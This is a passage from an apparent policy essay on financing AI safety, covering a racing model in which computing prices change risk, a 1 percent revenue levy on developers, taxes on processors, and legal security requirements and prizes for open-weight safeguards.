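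When the firms are identical, a higher price of computing makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, two firms each start with a safety value of 3, and a price rise makes both use a quarter as much computing for each purpose. The chance that neither causes a disaster starts at 56 percent. If θ is 2, weaker models are so much easier to control that each firm's safety value doubles to 6, and the chance rises to 73 percent. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of weaker models, so each value falls to about 2.1 and the chance drops to 46 percent.

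A firm's choices in the model don't change if the prize, the cost of a disaster and the price of computing all double, so doubling only the first two has the same effect as halving the price of computing. If restricting open weights raised the prize and the cost of a disaster in the same proportion for every closed developer, it would therefore improve safety only if θ were less than α/β. If safety becomes much harder as models improve (θ above α/β), the extra income would make the race more dangerous. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models.

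Subsidising one firm has less predictable effects. With a large enough subsidy, the firm's competitors effectively drop out and it can be very careful. A small subsidy can make things worse, even if it goes to a somewhat more safety-conscious firm, because the competitor may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them mathematically. They suggest studying discounts on computing for firms that commit to a certain level of safety, which might avoid some of the problem.

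### A 1 percent levy

A levy would let a government collect money from developers and choose who does the safety work. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $330 million, including $168 million in the third quarter. The nine-month total is about twice AISI's extra £120 million and nine times the £27 million in the Alignment Project.

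A levy on revenue is also steadier than a safety budget drawn from what is left after training. If free models took a tenth of Anthropic's sales over those nine months, the levy would raise $297 million instead of $330 million. Halving revenue would halve the levy, whereas it cut the safety budget by six-sevenths in the earlier example with fixed training costs. But the developer would have to pay the levy even in bad years, and might recover the money by cutting its own safety research. Letting it deduct in-house safety spending from the levy would reduce that temptation but bring back the relabelling problem.

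If the levy applied only to sales of closed models, Moonshot would pay nothing on Kimi K3, however much it earned from hosting the model. Meta would pay on Muse Spark but not on Muse Glimmer. This difference would be hard to justify if the levy were meant to make developers pay for the risks they create, because a published model may create more risk than a closed one of the same ability.

A levy on all paid access to models would also apply to Moonshot and the cloud companies that host its models, at least for sales in the government's jurisdiction. It would still collect little from open models. Open models handled most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in September, but they would have provided only 23% of the money raised there. A company that ran Kimi K3 on its own machines would pay no levy.

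Taxing advanced processors or rented computing would reach those users too. Gan mentions a 2025 paper on AI risk that ends with the question of whether a tax on such processors should fund safety research. The tax would fall on both open and closed developers, as long as they bought their computing where the government could tax it. It would raise the price of computing, which could make the race safer or more dangerous in the model by Jensen and colleagues, even before anybody spent the proceeds. University researchers would need an exemption or refund, because otherwise the tax would take money from some of the people it was meant to help.

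### Research and safeguards inside a company

Outside money can replace a developer's spending on research more easily than its spending on safeguards. Very few of the safety papers and posts in the review described earlier depended on a frontier model for their main result. A levy of a few hundred million dollars a year could pay for much of the research that doesn't require one, although experienced researchers would be harder to find than the money. Funders of work that needs the newest models would also have to secure access to them.

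A foundation can't protect Claude's weights from theft or monitor OpenAI's agents during an internal test, because only people who control each company's systems can do that. A government could give a developer a grant for this work, but Anthropic has so much cash that the grant would probably pay for security it would have bought anyway.

For safeguards like these, a legal requirement is a closer substitute for voluntary spending. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be able to require security that can withstand hackers working for a state, and to hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Security would then be a cost of running a frontier model, much as brakes are a cost of making a car. A developer that lost income would have to cut other spending or stop running models it couldn't afford to protect. The rule would need inspectors and penalties, but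 it wouldn't depend on the developer being comfortably profitable.

Open-weight models need a different kind of support, because their safeguards have to keep working after the developer gives up control. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product if someone develops it. A government might promise $50 million for the first method that keeps a published model from relearning dangerous biology throughout a million steps of retraining. That would give companies a reason to work on safeguards that customers won't pay for. The government could then let every developer use the method for free, but it would still need a law or an agreement with other countries to make Moonshot use it.
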